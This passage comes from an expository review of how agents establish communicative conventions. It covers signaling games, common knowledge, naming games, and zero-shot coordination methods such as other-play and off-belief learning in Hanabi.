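Strong and weak applicants are equally common, and each decides whether to apply. Not applying earns 0. A strong applicant who applies earns 2 if accepted and −2 if rejected, while a weak one earns 1 if accepted and −3 if rejected. The employer gains 2 by accepting a strong applicant, loses 1 by accepting a weak one, and gets 0 by rejecting either, so it should accept if the chance that an applicant is strong is above 1/3.

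Suppose applicants initially think that rejection is more likely than acceptance. If they care only about the current round, none of them applies or finds out how the employer would respond. Patient applicants apply to find out. Applying always earns a strong applicant 1 more than a weak one, so strong applicants persist at least as long as weak ones. The employer eventually learns that enough applicants are strong and begins to accept them. In one numerical case, this happened if applicants valued a payoff in the next round at least 92% as much as the same payoff now.

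A patient sender can use the Gittins index to choose which signal to try. A signal's index is the highest average payoff per round that the sender can expect from using it repeatedly and stopping at the best moment, with later rounds counting for less. Suppose a signal is equally likely to always earn 1 or always earn 0. Its index is 1/2 for a sender who cares only about the current round. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the index is 0.91, because the sender can drop a bad signal after one failure but keep using a good one.

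Fudenberg and He call a signal more compatible with type A than with type B if it is strictly the best signal for A whenever it is at least as good as any other for B. They proved that, across the population, A sends such a signal at least as often as B does. When agents are long-lived and patient enough, receivers learn this from experience. An unexpected signal should therefore not make receivers think that B has become more likely relative to A, provided that some response to the signal could make A better off than it is now.

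The proof needs patient senders, because with a fixed level of patience, senders may keep false beliefs about signals they don't use, however long they live. Types that start with the same beliefs can end up with different ones, because one type tries a signal for a while and another never does.

The theorem covers games in which the players' interests conflict as well as those in which they agree. Players don't know each other's payoffs. After each round they see the signal, the response and the sender's type, but not how the receiver would have responded to another signal. They meet a new anonymous partner each round, so a sender learns how receivers behave on average but not what any particular receiver believes.

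The theorem is little help in the flag game because it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which the lookout always raises red. If red is better than blue at bringing the partner to the south landing, it must be worse at bringing the partner north, so neither flag is more compatible with one direction than the other.

### Experimenting at random

Thompson sampling is a simpler way to keep experimenting. In each round, an agent draws one possibility at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. An uncertain agent therefore tries different things and experiments less as it learns.

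*The Signaler-Responder Game* (Bhuckory and Krishnamachari, 2024) applies this method to a game in which a sender sometimes needs help. The sender can signal always, never, only when it needs help, or only when it doesn't. The receiver can respond to signals or ignore them. Both earn a reward when the receiver responds to a real need, but the sender incurs a penalty for signaling and for unmet needs, and the receiver incurs one for responding. Each agent knows its own rewards and penalties. The sender has to learn how often it will need help and how often the receiver will respond, while the receiver has to learn how often a signal reflects a real need.

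Never signaling and never responding is always an equilibrium. With the default settings, the reward is 1 and responding lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.8, so the receiver should respond only if the chance of a real need is above 0.8. Its initial estimate of that chance averages 1/2, so it would never respond if it acted on the average. With Thompson sampling, it acts on a random draw from its beliefs instead. The first draw is above 0.8 about 10% of the time, which gives the pair a chance to learn that cooperation is worthwhile.

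In the simulations, the sender learned to signal only when it needed help, and the receiver learned to respond. When signaling and responding each carried a penalty of 2, which was more than the agents could gain, they learned to do neither. Communication could also fail when signaling carried no penalty. If needs were rare, the sender signaled constantly in about half of the rounds, and the receiver learned to ignore it.

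Bhuckory and Krishnamachari did not prove that their agents always reach a good equilibrium. They write that the receiver learns from signals it has responded to, but their printed algorithm counts every ignored signal as evidence against a real need. A receiver that followed this algorithm would soon stop responding, so the reported results fit the written description better.

The agents were slow to adapt when the costs changed, because they first had to unlearn beliefs built up over thousands of rounds. They adapted much faster if they reset to their initial beliefs after each change, but the simulation notified them of those changes.

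Thompson sampling would also keep Brochhagen's sender from giving up on "bat". After the failure that lowered the probability of a zoologist to 0.31, the sender would still imagine a zoologist in 31% of rounds and a baseball player in the rest. It would say "bat" for the animal when it imagined a zoologist and for the equipment when it imagined a baseball player, and would eventually learn which receiver it had. But if the receiver had no leaning, and the sender considered only those two possibilities, it would never learn to stop. It would go on using "bat" in half of all rounds, and each use would earn 0.2 less on average than a long phrase.

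## Whether agents must know that they understand each other

Urn learners reach a signaling system without any beliefs about each other, and Brochhagen's sender needs only a guess about the receiver's prior. Lewis's definition of convention, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires much more. A convention must be arbitrary, people must want to conform to it and have roughly the same preferences, and all of this must be common knowledge among them.

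### Lewis's argument

The case for common knowledge starts from the fact that several systems are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the case using a couple who lose each other in a department store, and it applies to the flags as follows.

1. Red for north works only if the partner reads it as north, so the lookout should use it only if confident that the partner will.
2. The partner should read red as north only if confident that the lookout uses it that way.
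3. The lookout knows that the partner reasons like this. To be confident about what the partner will do, the lookout must be confident that the partner is confident about the lookout.
4. The partner can reason about the lookout in the same way, so each level of confidence needs another beneath it.
5. Common knowledge that red means north supplies every level at once.

Lewis's levels are reasons to believe, meaning conclusions that people would be entitled to draw even if they never do. A shared basis, such as a success that both agents can see, gives them reasons at every level if each also knows that the other draws the same conclusions from the same evidence. Sillari (2008), in *Common Knowledge and Convention*, argues that Lewis's account is therefore really about common reason to believe.

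Common knowledge also helps people deal with strangers. On Lewis's view, someone who has often seen a regularity succeed, and rarely seen it fail, can expect their neighbors to have had the same experience. A few encounters can then support expectations about a whole community.

The third step is the weak one. The lookout may be confident simply because the partner has run north on the last fifty red flags, and that record is evidence of what the partner will do, whatever the partner's reasons. The argument shows that common knowledge would justify confidence, but not that nothing else could. It is most persuasive for agents who have no record of each other's behavior.

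### Populations that never think about each other

In *Establishing conventional communication systems*, the psychologist Dale Barr (2004) used simulated agents to test whether a whole community could come to share meanings for signals without common knowledge. There were four meanings and four signals, and each agent used the same code to speak and to interpret. In every round the agents paired off, and each speaker went through the four meanings in random order. After each signal, both agents learned whether the listener had arrived at the speaker's meaning, but a listener who was wrong wasn't told the right meaning. The agents kept no record of who their partners were and had no concept of a community.

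Barr tested two learning methods. In one, each agent was a small neural network that strengthened the link between a meaning and a signal after a success, weakened it after a failure, and adjusted the meaning's links to the other signals in the opposite direction. In the other, called Stay–Switch, an agent always had one of the 24 possible one-to-one codes. After a failure, the agent might swap the failed signal with its least reliable one, with a probability equal to the share of remembered uses in which the failed signal had been unsuccessful.

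The neural networks converged on a single code in all 100 runs at each of four population sizes. This took 178 rounds on average with 10,000 agents, only 86 more than with 100. In 178 rounds, an agent could have met at most 2% of the other agents in a population of 10,000, so it shared the code mostly with agents it had never met.

This perfect record depends on well-chosen learning rates. Barr first searched a grid of settings with populations of 100, and only 28% of them had at least one run in ten that converged. The main simulations used the best of these settings. Stay–Switch agents did much worse in large populations. They reached a single code with 100 agents, but with 500 they did so only if they remembered exactly two earlier interactions, and with 1,000 or more they never did.

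Barr then spread 1,000 agents across a plane, where they mostly talked to their neighbors. When each agent had about nine regular partners, 85% of the Stay–Switch populations now converged within 1,000 rounds, compared with only 44% when each had 27. The neural network populations converged more often with more partners, but even with 27, only 40% converged in time. Populations that didn't converge formed regional dialects, and neighboring dialects tended to resemble each other.

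A converged population shares meanings in two of the three senses distinguished earlier. Its members communicate successfully, and each signal means the same thing to all of them, since all four meanings come up in every exchange. But they don't know that they share these meanings, so neither convergence nor success requires common knowledge for a code this small.

Barr goes further and suggests that trying to acquire common knowledge could sometimes prevent a convention from forming, because Stay–Switch agents did worse with longer memories. But a long memory is not common knowledge, because it holds past exchanges and no beliefs about what other agents believe. The older exchanges date from when the population used other codes, so the result shows that outdated evidence is harmful while agents are still changing their codes.

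Barr describes an experiment by Garrod and Doherty (1994) in which people played a maze game with a series of partners. Nobody told them that their partners all came from one group, yet nearly the whole group came to describe locations the same way. Barr admits that the players may have guessed from their partners' similar behavior that they belonged to a community.

Barr doesn't deny that people have and use beliefs about what their community knows. These beliefs would matter when experience and convention conflict. After a week with a partner who uses red for south, a person should still use red for north with the next stranger if that is the known custom, but Barr's agents would keep using red for south.

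### When the sender may lack the word

Even if a convention can form without common knowledge, agents may communicate less well without it. Blume and Board (2013), in *Language Barriers*, study players who don't know which messages their partner can use or understand. They find that communication generally remains possible but can be severely impaired, even when everyone has enough language for the task and this is common knowledge.

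An example in Blume and Board's 2009 draft of *Language Barriers* shows how the damage arises. In a beach version of the example, a boat is equally likely to land anywhere along one kilometer. The lookout sees where the boat is heading, the partner chooses where to stand, and both lose the square of the distance between the partner and the boat. If both know that the lookout has a red and a blue flag, the best plan is for the lookout to raise red for the northern half and blue for the southern half. The partner then stands 250 meters from the northern end on red and 750 meters from it on blue.

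Now suppose the lookout always has the red flag but has the blue one only with probability *p*, and the partner can't see which. A red flag may mean that the boat is in the north, or that the lookout has nothing else to raise. The partner compromises by standing closer to the middle. Red then becomes useful for more of the beach, so a lookout with both flags raises it for any boat up to a fraction

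θ = (4*p* − 3 + √(9 − 8*p*)) / 4*p*

of the way down. A boat at this point is equally far from the partner's two standing places. With *p* = 1/2, the lookout switches to blue at 618 meters, and the partner stands at 427 meters on red and 809 on blue. A partner who discovered the truth would want to move after a red flag, to 309 meters if the lookout has both flags and to 500 if it has only one.

Both players are doing the best they can, and each knows the other's strategy. The partner still can't tell which part of the beach a red flag stands for, because that depends on a fact about the lookout's vocabulary that only the lookout knows.

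### Doubts about doubts

A lookout who has both flags may doubt that the partner knows this, even when the partner does. Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, use a five-case example to show that this doubt alone can shift the code. The cases are equally likely, and the lookout has only the red flag in case 1 and both flags in the rest. The last column, calculated from their solution, compares the average loss with that of the best two-flag code.

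| Case | Lookout can't rule out | Partner can't rule out | Lookout raises red up to | Partner stands on red / blue | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | case 2 | always | 420 m / 774 m | – |
| 2 | case 3 | case 1 | 549 m | 420 m / 774 m | 59% |
| 3 | case 2 | case 4 | 549 m | 265 m / 764 m | 3% |
| 4 | case 5 | case 3 | 510 m | 265 m / 764 m | 0.6% |
| 5 | case 4 | – | 510 m | 255 m / 755 m | 0.1% |

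In case 5, the partner knows that the lookout has both flags, the lookout knows that the partner knows, and the partner knows this too. They should switch flags at 500 meters, but they don't. The lookout thinks it might be case 4, where the partner would think it might be case 3. In case 3, the lookout would think it might be case 2, where the partner suspects that there is only one flag. That partner stands near the middle when the flag is red, which leads the lookout to use red for more of the beach. Partners in higher-numbered cases adjust to this, and lookouts adjust to those partners.

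Nearly all of the harm occurs in case 2, where the partner doesn't know what flags the lookout has. Doubts about doubts add very little. Blume and Board prove more generally that the average loss from all higher-order doubts is close to zero if the players' interests coincide, they use the best available strategies, and the receiver is almost always right about the sender's vocabulary.

The loss from lacking common knowledge can stay large in particular cases, provided they are rare. In another example, a customer may or may not know the term "bow saw", and the clerk may or may not know whether the customer does. If the customer's vocabulary were common knowledge, the best code would earn the pair 8.67 on average. If the doubts instead continue through endless levels, with each case much less likely than the one before, the pair earn 8.33 even in cases with many levels of knowledge, because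 their code has to suit the more common cases with fewer levels.

Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, finds that players may be unable to communicate perfectly even though each knows that the sender has enough messages to describe every state. A rich enough language makes perfect communication possible again. Roughly, the sender needs many messages compared with the number of states of knowledge that the sender thinks the receiver might consider possible for the sender.

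### When interests diverge

Uncertainty about each other's uncertainty can do great harm when the players' interests differ even slightly. Blume and Board's example can be told as a story about two investors. Only one of them, the sender, knows whether a joint venture is sound. If it is sound, each earns 3 when both invest, but when only one invests, that person loses 10 and the other earns 2. If the venture is unsound, each loses 9 or 10 when either invests, and each earns 1 when neither does.

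The sender can say "go" or "stop". If it is common knowledge that both words are available, the sender can say "go" when the venture is sound, and both invest. Suppose instead there is a ladder of doubts like the one on the beach, and at the bottom the sender may know only one of the words. A receiver there can't tell whether "go" is a recommendation or the only word the sender has, and so doesn't invest. A sender who can't rule out such a receiver doesn't invest either. But this sender still wants the receiver to invest, because 2 is better than 1, and would say "go" about a sound venture if that might work. A receiver one step up therefore can't trust "go" either. The same problem repeats at every step, so nobody ever invests, however many levels of knowledge they have.

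Such ladders needn't be exotic. One arises whenever two people keep confirming each other's last confirmation and any message may get lost.

On the beach, by contrast, the lookout gains nothing by misleading the partner, so trust doesn't break down in this way. This is awkward for Lewis because his definition requires people to have roughly the same preferences, and common knowledge of language appears to matter least, on average, when they do. However, Blume and Board's players are unsure only about each other's vocabulary. They are in equilibrium and so already know each other's strategies. The calculation therefore doesn't show what happens to agents who are still unsure which convention is in force.

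Sillari concludes that common knowledge may belong in an accurate description of human conventions but isn't needed in a rational reconstruction of them. The simulations and the theory both support the claim that it isn't needed in a rational reconstruction. Whether people rely on common knowledge is an empirical question. Barr cites experiments in which listeners considered objects even though they had clear evidence that the speaker didn't know about them.

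### The same word and different conclusions

People can also know the same words but apply them to different ranges of things. *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) gives the example of a car that is equally likely to be any of three shades of red. Ann calls the first two shades burgundy, while Ben calls the last two burgundy. The car is the middle shade, so both consider it burgundy.

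| Shade | Ann calls it | Ben calls it | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | burgundy | rosewood | yes |
| Middle | burgundy | burgundy | yes |
| Last | scarlet | burgundy | no |

The statement in the last column is about the car's exact wavelength, and Ann and Ben understand it the same way. Ann concludes from "burgundy" that the shade is the first or the middle one, so she is certain the statement is true. Ben concludes that it is the middle or the last one, so he gives the statement a probability of 1/2. They started with the same prior and received what both would describe as the same information.

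Economists often justify assuming a common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different beliefs. Halpern and Kets conclude that this argument fails if the information is ambiguous. Two people may disagree even if each knows that the other received the same signal, unless the signal is common knowledge.

This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, under which people with a common prior can't disagree if their probabilities are common knowledge. Here they aren't common knowledge, because Ann doesn't know whether Ben's probability is 1/2 or 1. If she announces that she is certain, Ben can work out that the car is not the last shade, and he becomes certain too. But he can do this only because the model assumes he knows where Ann draws her boundaries. Otherwise he would have to learn them first.

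### Paying for different priors with longer messages

Different priors don't rule out reliable communication if agents are willing to say more. Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a Common Prior*, ask how long a message must be if the sender's prior is *P* and the receiver's is *Q*. Neither knows the other's prior, but both know a number α that limits the difference. For every meaning *m*,

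*P*(*m*)/α ≤ *Q*(*m*) ≤ α*P*(*m*).

The scheme needs a public source of random bits that the sender and receiver can both read. They use it as a dictionary that gives every meaning its own endless random string of bits. To convey *m*, the sender transmits *m*'s string from the start and stops once no other meaning with a probability of at least *P*(*m*)/α² has a string that begins with the same bits. The receiver then picks the meaning that is most probable under *Q* among those whose strings begin with the transmitted bits.

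The receiver always picks correctly. Any wrong meaning *m*′ that still fits must have *P*(*m*′) below *P*(*m*)/α². The receiver's probability for *m*′ is at most α times *P*(*m*′), so it is below *P*(*m*)/α, while the receiver's probability for *m* is at least *P*(*m*)/α.

Probabilities add up to 1, so at most α²/*P*(*m*) meanings are likely enough to need ruling out. Each extra bit rules out about half of those that remain. The average length of a message is therefore at most

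*H*(*P*) + 2 log₂ α + a constant,

where *H*(*P*), the entropy of the sender's prior, is roughly the shortest average length possible if the two priors are identical. If the priors differ by a factor of at most 2, the difference adds about two bits. A factor of 16 adds about eight.

The sender deliberately leaves the message ambiguous, but only between the intended meaning and others so unlikely that no receiver within the limit would choose them. Brochhagen's sender has to guess the receiver's prior and risk being misunderstood, whereas this one avoids that risk because it knows how wrong its guess could be. The bound is useful only when there are many meanings. For the zoologist and the baseball player, whose priors for "bat" differ by a factor of nine, it allows more than six extra bits, although one bit could name either meaning.

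Shared randomness is a strong assumption, because it gives both agents the same dictionary before they communicate. The result shows that agents who already agree on a code can cope with different expectations about what someone will say, but it doesn't explain how they come to agree on the code. Haramaty and Sudan later found schemes that work without shared randomness, but with weaker guarantees.

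### From partners to a community

Barr's agents treat all experience alike, so one unusual partner can change how they speak to everyone. An agent that learned about each partner separately would instead start from nothing with every stranger. *From Partners to Populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model between these extremes.

In their hierarchical Bayesian model, each partner *k* has a lexicon φ*k*, which says what that partner means by each word. Lexicons vary from person to person around community-wide tendencies Θ. An agent can observe neither. It sees only *D*k, its exchanges with each partner, and updates its beliefs about everything together:

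*P*(Θ, φ₁, φ₂, … | *D*) ∝ *P*(Θ) × Π *P*(φ*k* | Θ) *P*(*D*k | φ*k*),

where the product runs over all the partners so far. Evidence about one partner changes the agent's beliefs about the community, and these become its prior for the next partner.

In a simplified example of this effect with flags, a newcomer knows that 90% of a community use the same one of two systems, but not which one, and considers both equally likely. The newcomer's first partner uses red for north. The newcomer now believes with probability 0.9 that red is the majority's signal for north, and expects the next partner to use it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second partner also uses red for north, the probability for a third rises to 0.89. If the second partner uses red for south, the probability for a third falls back to 0.5, but the newcomer should still use red for north with the first partner.

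A thousand more rounds with the first partner would not change the 0.82, because they provide no evidence about anyone else. The model therefore predicts that people will quickly form pacts with individual partners but slowly form expectations about the whole community. Hawkins and colleagues tested this by having people describe abstract shapes to several partners in turn. People shortened their descriptions with each partner and lengthened them again when the partner changed, but they started with shorter descriptions for later partners than for earlier ones.

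Lewis appealed to common knowledge to explain how a few encounters can justify expectations about strangers. The hierarchical model provides such expectations from much weaker assumptions. The newcomer has beliefs about how people use flags, but doesn't need any about what those people believe the newcomer believes.

### Accepting a name on one's own evidence

Agents can even arrive at names that reflect what all of them have seen, although none has access to another's evidence. Researchers study this with naming games, in which agents repeatedly propose names for things. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which two agents attend to the same object but perceive it differently. The speaker picks a name at random, favoring names that better fit its own perception. The listener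 either adopts that name or keeps the one it had, and nobody tells the agents whether they are right.

If the listener currently uses the name *w* and hears *w*′, it accepts with probability

min(1, *P*(*z* | *w*′) / *P*(*z* | *w*)).

Here *z* is the listener's own internal representation of the object, and *P*(*z* | *w*) is the probability the listener assigns to that representation for an object named *w*. The listener always accepts a new name that fits its representation at least as well as the current name does. It accepts a worse name with a probability equal to the ratio of the two fits. The only information the calculation uses from the speaker is the name.

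Suppose Iris and Paul, the mechanics from the earlier example, need a name for a new kind of fault and are considering "rattle" and "drip". Iris goes by the noise, which is four times as likely for a rattle (0.8 against 0.2). Paul goes by what he sees, which is twice as likely for a drip (0.6 against 0.3). Someone with both kinds of evidence would multiply the likelihoods, getting 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "rattle" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "drip", and favor "rattle" two to one.

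When Iris speaks, she says "rattle" 80% of the time. If Paul has been saying "drip", he accepts "rattle" half the time, so he switches with probability 0.4. If he has been saying "rattle", he always accepts "drip", which she says 20% of the time, so he switches back with probability 0.2. In the long run he uses "rattle" two-thirds of the time, which is exactly the share the combined evidence supports. The same calculation gives two-thirds for Iris when Paul speaks.

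This works because the rule is a case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The speaker's choice of name already reflects the speaker's evidence, and the acceptance rule adds the listener's. Taniguchi and colleagues proved that the game draws samples from the distribution over names given both agents' observations, so it approximates what a single observer with access to both minds would infer. In their simulations, pairs of neural agents that saw different views of handwritten digits and fruit came to share names for them, and each agent became better at sorting the images into categories.

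The guarantee holds only if both agents attend to the same object and start with the same prior over names, the speaker chooses names in proportion to its real beliefs, and the listener judges those names honestly. Even then, the agents share a distribution over names rather than a fixed name. Iris and Paul will sometimes use different words for the same fault because their combined evidence doesn't determine a single name.

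## Neural agents that model a partner's beliefs, and coordination with strangers

Brochhagen's sender could consider every prior its receiver might have, but a bridge player can't consider all of the roughly 8 billion hands a partner might hold. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate a partner's private information from its actions. The networks can do this well for partners they have trained with. Doing it for strangers is harder, and researchers have tried both restricting the conventions that agents form and preparing agents to interpret unfamiliar ones.

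### Paying an agent to be understood

In *Learning Multi-agent Implicit Communication Through Actions* (2018), Tian, Zou and colleagues trained agents to bid in the card game bridge. Two partners each hold 13 cards that the other can't see. They take turns bidding, and each bid names a level from 1 to 7 and a trump suit, or no trumps. Every bid must be higher than the one before, and the last becomes the contract they have to fulfill. Partners can use bids to signal what they hold, but each bid also commits them to a contract at least that high. In this version the opposing pair always passes, so the partners' interests coincide.

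Each agent has two parts. A belief module looks at the bids so far and estimates, for each of the 52 cards, the probability that the partner holds it. A policy module combines these estimates with the agent's own cards and chooses a bid. Tian and colleagues trained the parts in turn:

1. They trained a first policy that considered only its own hand.
2. They let two copies of the policy bid together and recorded the bids and hands.
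3. They trained the belief module on these records to predict the partner's cards from the bids.
4. They kept the belief module fixed and trained the policy by reinforcement learning.
5. They returned to step 2, because the new policy bid differently from the old one.

They went through this cycle eight times, and later named the method policy belief learning.

In step 4 an agent earns the score for the contract plus an extra reward for informing its partner:

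*D*(*b*best, *x*) − *D*(*b*new, *x*).

Here *x* is the agent's hand, *b*new is the partner's estimate of it after the bid, and *b*best is the partner's most accurate estimate before the bid. *D* measures how far an estimate is from the truth. Suppose North holds the ace of clubs, and South initially gives this a probability of 1/4. The distance for this card is log 4, or 1.39. If North's bid raises the probability to 1/2, the distance falls to 0.69, so North earns about 0.69. If North's next bid lowers the probability to 0.4, North loses 0.22, and raising it to 1/2 again earns nothing. An agent therefore can't be rewarded twice for the same information, which may have been possible with the learning credit in Tang's simulation.

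On 30,000 new deals, these agents scored 7.9% more than agents that ignored their partners. The best earlier method's margin was 5.9%, even though it received extra information about the scores during training. Agents with a belief module and no communication reward also beat those that ignored their partners, but learned more slowly and less steadily than agents with the reward.

The agents estimated their partners' hands accurately from opening bids. Bridge players rate a hand by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. Agents that opened with one club held 4.7 points in clubs on average, and their partners estimated 4.8. The best contract in this game was at level 1 in 92% of deals and at level 6 or 7 in the rest. Agents still often bid at level 3 to show a fairly strong hand, and the partner then went to level 6 if its own hand was strong and passed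 if it was not.

The communication reward also made agents bid too often. Both partners should pass on 21.5% of the deals, but agents with the reward did so on only 18.3%. Agents without it did so on 22.3%.

### Why success in training can mislead

Tian and colleagues' agents always played with copies of themselves (self-play). The bidder and its partner had the same belief module, so the communication reward measured how well a copy would understand the bid. A stranger might read it differently. Agents with about 16 points opened one no-trump in the first version of the paper, but four clubs or four diamonds in the later version. Either code works between copies, but agents from different versions could misread each other's strong hands.

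Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Researchers have mostly used Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a benchmark. The deck has five colors with ranks from 1 to 5, and the players try to play each color in order. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one color or rank. Three wrong plays end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

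In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested 12 agents trained by self-play with a leading method of the time. The agents scored an average of 23.97 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

This problem can appear only in games with several equally good conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a toy version of Hanabi that has only one best policy for self-play, so agents don't have to choose between conventions. The paper changes the payoffs so that there are two equally good conventions and a safe option.

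### Other-play removes arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues' remedy is other-play, which trains an agent with a copy of itself that has the labels scrambled. Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only one time in nine. Other-play shuffles the nine identical levers between the two copies during training. Only the tenth lever stays the same under every shuffle, so the agents learn to pull it and get 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

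In general, other-play looks for the policy with the highest average value of

*J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where *J* is the score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ swaps the colors. An agent can't learn to use "green" to mean "play your rightmost card", because its partner may see the green cards as yellow.

Adding other-play alone raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable alone raised it to 17.65, and using both methods raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout.

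The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. Yet the self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. Agreement between runs of the same program is therefore weak evidence that an agent can play with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether such methods still work when details of the implementation differ.

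Other-play removes only conventions that depend on labels. One agent used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are shuffled but confuses a partner who hasn't learned it. The designer also has to know which relabelings leave the game unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by learning transformations that preserve the expected score. Agents trained with 11 of these transformations averaged 23.59 points in Hanabi when their partner's policy was transformed in the same ways. This score measures robustness to those transformations, not performance with strangers.

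### Off-belief learning changes how agents read the past

In self-play any habit can become a signal, because each agent interprets its partner's actions in light of that partner's habits. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, broke this link. Their agents interpret all past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, but plan on the assumption that everyone will play well from now on. An agent's probability for a hidden hand *h* is proportional to

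*P*(*h*) × *P*(*o* | *h*) × Π π₀(*a* | *h*),

where *o* is what the rules have revealed and the product runs over the partner's past actions *a*. If π₀ acts at random, the product is the same for every hand and drops out. A hint that a card is green then means only that the card is green.

The researchers illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light for free, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Ten pairs trained by self-play all used the light, but some used it for the cat and others for the dog, so in cross-play they earned 10 about half the time and lost 10 otherwise. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner. Bob could learn nothing from a light that might have come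 on at random, but with the barrier gone he could see the animal, whatever Alice's reasons for removing it.

Agents can then add conventions one level at a time. Level 1 uses the random policy as π₀, level 2 uses the level-1 policy, and so on. A level-2 agent expects its partner to share useful facts, so it can infer that a card its partner hinted at probably matters. Hu, Lerer and colleagues proved that, for a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, each π₀ leads to exactly one policy, so separate training runs should agree.

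The table gives average Hanabi scores for two players. The last column shows how the agents did with a bot that imitated human games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (different network) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
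| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Players scored nearly 21 at level 1 by relying on the literal content of hints. K-level reasoning, in which each level learns the best response to the level below, did worse than other-play in cross-play but better with the human-like bot, so a higher cross-play score doesn't guarantee better play with people. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, later made this method competitive by training all levels at the same time.

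Neither other-play nor off-belief learning could give the lookout's flags a meaning. Other-play would swap red and blue in half of all games, so a signaling system would succeed half the time, no better than ignoring the flags. An off-belief partner would assume the lookout had raised a flag at random and would run either way equally often. The lookout would then have no reason to prefer red or blue for northern boats, and the same problem would recur at every later level. This is the right result for two strangers who meet once. Hu, Lerer and colleagues note that in longer games people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions as they play, which off-belief learning doesn't capture.

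### Learning to read many conventions

In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained a model to interpret agents' conventions without changing them. A Hanabi player can use Bayes' rule to infer its own cards from its partner's actions only if it knows the partner's policy. The researchers instead trained a neural network on games played by several different policies to predict a player's hidden cards from the record of the game. They then tested it on games played by a policy that was not in the training data.

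Thirteen agents trained by self-play scored an average of 23.97 when paired with themselves and 6.26 when paired with each other. Twelve agents trained by other-play averaged 23.1 with themselves and 16.88 with each other. Belief models trained on 6 or 12 policies predicted the cards in a new policy's games almost as accurately as a model trained on that policy itself.

An agent can sample possible hands from the model's predictions, simulate what would follow each action, and choose the best action. It can also take the model's internal state as an input while it learns to play with a range of partners. Muglich and colleagues report that these methods greatly improved play with new partners. The models can also help an outside observer interpret the agents' conventions.

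The approach resembles the hierarchical model from Hawkins and colleagues, in which experience with several partners becomes the prior for the next one. It has the same limitation, since a new partner may be unlike anything the agent has learned to expect. The accuracy test used a new policy, but one produced by the same training method as the others. Muglich and colleagues suspect that the model generalizes best if it was trained on many policies, or at least on one that plays well with the new partner.

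### Programs written by language models

The best recent cross-play results come from a method with no special treatment of beliefs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as computer programs. Each model was told to write a program that could coordinate with independently written ones, but it had none of those to test with. It read a description of the game, wrote a program, tested the program by pairing it with itself, and revised it.

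The researchers compared six runs per model with published results for earlier methods. Their games included Overcooked V2, in which players prepare food together, and Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory. The table gives cross-play scores for two of the models. The two Overcooked layouts require partners to form a convention during the game.

| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
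|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, simple layout | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Overcooked V2, wide layout | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Pairs of people had an average score of 5.7 over 25 games of the nine-card version with imperfect memory. The coding agents also did well on new Overcooked layouts, and programs from different model families could work together. Some of the programs modeled their partner's responses, took on complementary roles or formed conventions as they played.

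In Hanabi, the programs did worse than the strongest trained agents in both self-play and cross-play. After the researchers gave the models a written description of a known set of human conventions, the programs did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. Chirra and colleagues trained a hybrid agent by self-play while steering it toward the moves that a model's program would choose. This agent roughly matched the strongest agents in self-play and cross-play, and scored highest with both the convention-following bot and bots trained on human games.

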